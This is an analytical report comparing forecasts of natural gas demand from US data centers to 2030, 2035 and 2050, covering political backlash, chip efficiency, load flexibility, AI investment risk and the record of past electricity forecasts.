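Few forecasts give data center demand as a volume of gas, and most that do stop at 2030. In 2024, Singer, Mehta and colleagues at Goldman Sachs expected data centers to add about 3.3 bcf/d by 2030, with gas plants supplying 60% of the new electricity. S&P Global estimated up to 3 bcf/d, or 6 if gas took a larger share, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. The energy data company Enverus calculated a maximum of 4.1 bcf/d if gas supplied every new data center, but was confident of only 2.1, from on-site plants.

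The gas producer EQT expects a much larger increase in gas demand, 10 bcf/d by 2030 and possibly 18, according to ScottMadden's *The Energy Industry in Charts*. EQT's forecast includes gas that would replace retiring coal plants, and the company has an interest in high forecasts.

The text of PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI’s energy demand* calls its 2035 figures additional demand, but the chart labels them as total demand. The chart is probably right, because the text also describes demand rising to those levels from about 1.6 bcf/d now. If so, growth would be 6.0 to 9.9 bcf/d, and BNEF's 15 bcf/d would be about 50% above PwC's highest case, instead of almost a third.

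The EIA does not report data centers' gas use separately from other gas burned for power. In the High Electricity Demand case of the EIA's *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026), servers use 818 TWh in 2050, and OK Energy Today reports another 84 TWh for the extra cooling. If gas supplied 40% of that electricity, its share of all US generation in the EIA's baseline, data centers would burn about 6.7 bcf/d.

The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projects that gas plants will generate 175 TWh more for the world's data centers by 2035, which would take about 3.2 bcf/d of gas. Kennedy (2026) gives three scenarios in *Quantifying the AI data centre backlash, in Bcf/d*, written for the gas market newsletter Energy Flux. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the forecaster's electricity numbers.

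| Forecaster | Published | End year | Gas, bcf/d | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | 2024 | 2030 | 3.3 | Growth |
| S&P Global, in DatacenterDynamics | 2024 | 2030 | 3 to 6 | Growth |
| Enverus | Not dated | 2030 | Up to 4.1 | Growth |
| EQT, in ScottMadden | Not dated | 2030 | 10 to 18 | Growth, including replacement of coal |
| PwC | 2026 | 2030 | 5.2, 5.8 or 8.0 | Probably total |
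| Kennedy | November 2026 | 2030 | 1.4, 3.8 or 6.4 | Growth |
| IEA | April 2025 | 2035 | about 3.2* | Growth, worldwide |
| BNEF | December 2025 | 2035 | 6.9 | Growth |
| PwC | 2026 | 2035 | 7.58, 8.55 or 11.47 | Probably total |
| BNEF | September 2026 | 2035 | 15, or about 18 with on-site gas added | Growth |
| Kennedy | November 2026 | 2035 | 3.7, 8.2 or 13.6 | Growth |
| Wood Mackenzie, in World Oil | July 2026 | Mid-2030s | 17 | Growth at all power plants |
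| EIA, high demand case | April 2026 | 2050 | about 6.7* | Total |

### Why the forecasts differ

BNEF's forecast of 15 bcf/d is much higher than the 3 to 6 bcf/d that JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, gives for various analyses, mainly because it includes five more years of fast growth, to 2035. BNEF expects 71 GW of new data centers by 2030. At 60% utilization, a 69% gas share and a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, they would burn about 4.8 bcf/d, which is within JPT's range.

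The older forecasts also started from much lower electricity demand. Goldman Sachs's commodities team now expects US data centers to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. If gas supplied 60% of that increase, as Singer and colleagues assumed, gas demand would rise by 3.4 bcf/d, and the growth Goldman once expected by 2030 would arrive three years early.

PwC assumes that other sources will supply 40% to 48% of the power for data centers by 2035, leaving 52% to 60% for gas, while BNEF puts gas's share at 69%. If PwC's highest case uses the 60% share, raising it to 69% would lift the total from 11.5 to 13.2 bcf/d. BNEF's total is about 16.5 bcf/d, including the gas data centers already burn, so the gas share would account for about a third of the difference.

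BNEF's gas share has some independent support. The EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) raises forecast electricity demand through 2027 without adding any power plants. Gas generation rose 94 TWh more than in the baseline and coal generation 31 TWh more, so gas met 75% of the extra demand. Over ten years, developers can also build wind and solar farms, which should lower gas's share. But EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* finds that gas still dominates the added supply under its reference policies. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* draws a similar conclusion from the EIA's long-range projections.

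Those projections are still far below BNEF's. The EIA expects US power plants to burn 38.1 to 50.4 bcf/d in 2050 in most of its cases, up from 35.2 in 2025. BNEF expects them to burn 54 bcf/d in 2035, more than the top of the EIA's range and 15 years earlier. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for the whole power sector is close to BNEF's, which gives BNEF's some support, but Wood Mackenzie doesn't publish how much of the growth is for data centers.

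### Local opposition and moratoria

In July 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul enacted the first statewide moratorium on data center development. It gives regulators up to a year to write rules that protect electricity customers, the environment and the grid. By that July, 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans, and nearly half of those proposals had failed, according to Latitude Media.

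Opposition was even stronger in the midterm elections of 3 November. According to *Data centres* (Mingle, 2026), voters voted against data centers in dozens of local ballot measures, and the industry's only win was in a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress.

The election result that could affect gas use most was in Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised a complete pause on new data center projects. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites Cleanview's estimate that a pause could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned data centers, depending on how the state carries it out.

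Many of those projects would have failed anyway. PwC's base case gives announced data centers a 72% chance of completion, while only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically begun operating. At those rates, between 27 and 64 GW of the Texas projects would have opened. If the state banned the projects permanently and none moved elsewhere, gas demand would be 1.8 to 4.3 bcf/d lower. But some developers would move to other states, and others would wait for the pause to end.

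A temporary halt would have a smaller effect. BNEF expects the US to add 14 to 15 GW of data centers a year, so a one-year nationwide halt would reduce gas use in 2035 by only about 1 bcf/d if construction then resumed at the same pace.

Politicians may not keep their promises. Heatmap argues that data centers probably didn't change many votes, although Democrats used them heavily in attack ads. The Tech Oversight Project, run by former Democratic staffers, counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid messages about holding technology companies accountable. If voters chose these candidates for other reasons, the winners may feel freer to compromise with developers. The ballot measures are better evidence of opposition because people voted on data centers directly. The backlash also crosses party lines, according to NGI's *What the US Midterm Shakeup Means for LNG, Natural Gas Pipelines*,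 so a change of party in the next election may not end it.

Kennedy's model is an attempt to estimate how the backlash could affect gas use. It starts with the 378 GW of gas plants in development across the US, then removes some to account for turbine shortages, permits and project failures. It also separates plants that supply the grid from on-site plants, and divides the on-site plants into those that run constantly and those that serve as backup or run only until the site is connected to the grid.

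In the "Backlash" scenario, permit disputes and waits for turbines slow construction, and data center demand grows at the IEA's slower pace. In the "Balanced build-out" scenario, demand follows the Berkeley researchers' main case, and turbine makers expand as planned. Gas use in these two scenarios differs by about 4.5 bcf/d in 2035. In the "AI race" scenario, the large technology companies build as much as they can.

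The 4.5 bcf/d is a poor estimate of what voters could achieve. Much of it comes from the gap between two electricity forecasts, and the IEA's forecast is lower partly because of shortages of chips and grid equipment, which have nothing to do with elections. The Berkeley forecast also ends in 2030, so the 2035 figure must rely on an extension of it.

Kennedy assumes that the grid can connect data centers as fast as they need power, and says that correcting this might lower the 2030 figures in the two faster scenarios but would barely change the 2035 figures. Even with this generous assumption, the "AI race" scenario reaches 13.6 bcf/d, less than BNEF's main projection.

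### More efficient chips and models

Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini AI model had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, mainly because of improvements to the model. If AI use had stayed the same, electricity demand would have fallen sharply.

While power is scarce, more efficient chips mostly increase the amount of computing rather than reduce electricity use. A developer with a one-gigawatt grid connection can install more chips and still use the whole gigawatt. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, and companies use the savings to run larger models. US data center capacity and demand grew by nearly 30% between the start of 2026 and late November, according to a Goldman Sachs note reported in Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

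Efficiency would reduce gas use if demand for computing grew more slowly than the efficiency of chips and models. If data centers' average draw in 2035 were 10% below BNEF's forecast of 120 GW, gas use would be about 1.3 bcf/d lower. Assumptions about demand and efficiency can matter much more over longer periods. The EIA's high demand case assumes that the number of AI servers keeps growing exponentially until 2050 and that their efficiency improves at its historical rate. In that case, servers use 84% more electricity in 2050 than in the baseline.

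### Data centers that cut their load

Data centers need fewer new power plants and lines if they can reduce their load when grid demand peaks, by postponing AI training or switching to batteries. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates that existing US grids could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. The estimate covers only generating capacity, so some sites would still have to wait for local power lines.

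This flexibility would reduce the number of new gas plants far more than the amount of gas burned. Cutting 0.25% from 15 bcf/d saves less than 0.04 bcf/d, and data centers that postpone work will use some of that power later. Flexibility could even raise total gas use by letting data centers connect to the grid sooner, so that more are open by 2035. S&P Global expects grid bottlenecks to push US data centers toward batteries, which could raise gas use in the same way.

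### A fall in AI investment

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Latitude Media. But investors can change their minds much faster than developers can build. After the midterms, a sell-off cut the value of technology and chip companies by trillions of dollars, Mingle reports.

The companies that BNEF expects to build most of the new capacity may be more vulnerable than these four, because many have never built a data center and would need outside money. If construction continued as forecast until 2030 and then stopped, US capacity would stay at 118 GW, having grown by 71 GW instead of 147 GW. If growth in gas use fell in proportion, it would be about 7 bcf/d instead of the 15 bcf/d BNEF forecasts.

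A modest fall in investment might mainly eliminate speculative projects, which BNEF has already partly discounted. A severe fall could reduce gas use sooner by leaving finished data centers half empty.

### What could raise the figure

BloombergNEF's chip sales scenario implies 63 GW more US data center capacity in 2033 than its main forecast. At 60% utilization, those extra data centers would burn about 4.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day if they got 69% of their power from gas plants on the grid, or about 7.5 billion if they all ran on on-site piston engines. The higher figure is more relevant if developers managed to build them all, because the grid would struggle to connect them. BloombergNEF counts 50 GW of speculative on-site gas projects with no opening date, which could supply some of that power.

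Goldman Sachs expects even faster growth in the near term. In its latest note, it forecasts that another 52 GW could come online in 2028 alone. Added to the roughly 95 GW it assumed for 2027, that would bring the total to almost 150 GW, well above the 118 GW that BNEF expects two years later. Goldman may count capacity more broadly than BNEF. But 52 GW is five times the most data center demand the grid has ever connected in a year, so the forecast is hard to believe without a very large amount of on-site power.

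Companies are already competing for that equipment. Kennedy cites a Financial Times report that in September the AI company Anthropic acquired a Texas developer's uncompleted order for Caterpillar generators. The generators total about 1.7 GW and reportedly cost about $3.4 billion. Kennedy points out that this doesn't increase the number of generators, because another buyer loses its place in the queue. New plants do increase supply, and US gas capacity under construction rose 76% to 52 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Human Progress.

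Faster grid connection could raise or lower gas use. Connecting 12 GW of data centers a year to the grid instead of 10 would add 20 GW of connections over a decade. Gas use would fall by about 0.9 bcf/d if those connections went to data centers that would otherwise have run on piston engines, but rise by about 1.4 bcf/d if they allowed additional data centers to open.

Federal support for fossil fuels also has mixed effects. In June 2025, the Trump administration proposed repealing power plant rules that would limit new gas turbines to 40% annual utilization. The EIA modeled a repeal and found that developers would build about 365 GW of gas plants by 2050 instead of 430 GW, because each could run more. But owners would close only about 70 GW of coal plants, compared with 100 GW or more in most other cases, and the coal plants that stayed open would take some of the market from gas. A bipartisan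 bill to reform permitting was before Congress after the midterms, and NGI's podcast discusses whether it can pass before the new members take office.

Slower growth of clean power would have a clearer effect. If gas supplied all of the added power instead of 69%, gas use would rise by about 4.4 bcf/d. This could happen without new policy if gas stays cheap. In the EIA's projections, developers build over five times as much wind power when gas is scarce and expensive as when it is plentiful.

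### The record of earlier forecasts

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect computers and the internet to use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, including Jonathan Koomey, soon found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In 2014, US data centers used less than 2% of the country's electricity, and adding the home and office computers that Huber and Mills also counted would still leave the total far below half.

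Official forecasters made smaller errors in the same direction. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency warned that US data centers could use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued, up from about 60 TWh in 2006. Actual use was around 70 to 80 TWh, partly because of the recession that began in late 2007.

In its 2005 outlook, the EIA expected total US electricity sales to grow by nearly 2% a year, but demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* compares this and other past forecasts with actual sales.

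Data centers did far more computing over those years, but they became much more efficient. Most servers had been idle for much of the day, and new software let one machine do the work of several. Companies also moved their computing from office server rooms to large cloud data centers. An old server room could use as much electricity for cooling and power conversion as for its computers, while the best large sites cut that overhead to about 10% of the electricity their computers used. Chips improved quickly too. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centers did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, but used only 6% more electricity.

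Data centers can't repeat some of those savings. A site whose overhead is already 10% has little left to gain from better cooling, and AI training servers are rarely idle. Newer AI chips do more work per unit of electricity but also draw more power each, and companies are buying far more of them. US data centers now use roughly 248 TWh a year, more than three times the figure of about 76 TWh in 2018.

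The Berkeley researchers expect inference servers to be lightly used in 2030, so operators could in principle handle the same requests with fewer machines. Part of the industry could therefore repeat the efficiency gains of the 2010s, though recent demand shows no sign that this has begun.

Since AI growth began, forecasts have more often been too low than too high. BNEF has repeatedly raised its capacity forecasts, and Goldman's early gas estimate now looks small. Goldman's forecast for 2026 has been more accurate. The bank expected data center demand to rise 32%, from 31 to 41 GW, and by late November it reported an increase of nearly 30%. However, a one-year forecast is much easier than a long-range one because the buildings are already under construction.

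The two periods show that forecasters tend to miss changes in the trend. They missed the coming gains in efficiency in 1999 and the speed of AI construction in the early 2020s. BNEF's projection could be wrong in the same way if growth slowed after 2030, but the history can't be used to predict when that might happen.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If state lawmakers limit data centers after reading that the centers will raise gas prices and emissions, gas use will be lower than predicted. The forecast may still have accurately described what would have happened without the new law.

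The projection can also help bring about the gas use it predicts. A utility that expects large data centers may order gas turbines for the early 2030s, and once it has paid for them, it has a reason to look for customers. In the early 2000s, US developers built far more gas plants than the market needed, partly because they expected demand to keep growing. Many of the plants ran little until shale drilling made gas cheap. Utilities then ran them more and coal plants less, so the mistaken forecasts still affected which fuel Americans burned.

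In 2035, analysts will be able to separate these effects by checking each part of BNEF's forecast. If state restrictions hold capacity to 120 GW but gas supplies 69% of the added power, BNEF will have been right about gas's share but will have underestimated the restrictions. If 194 GW of data centers open but add only 10 bcf/d of gas demand, the error will be in BNEF's assumptions about utilization, gas share or power plant efficiency.
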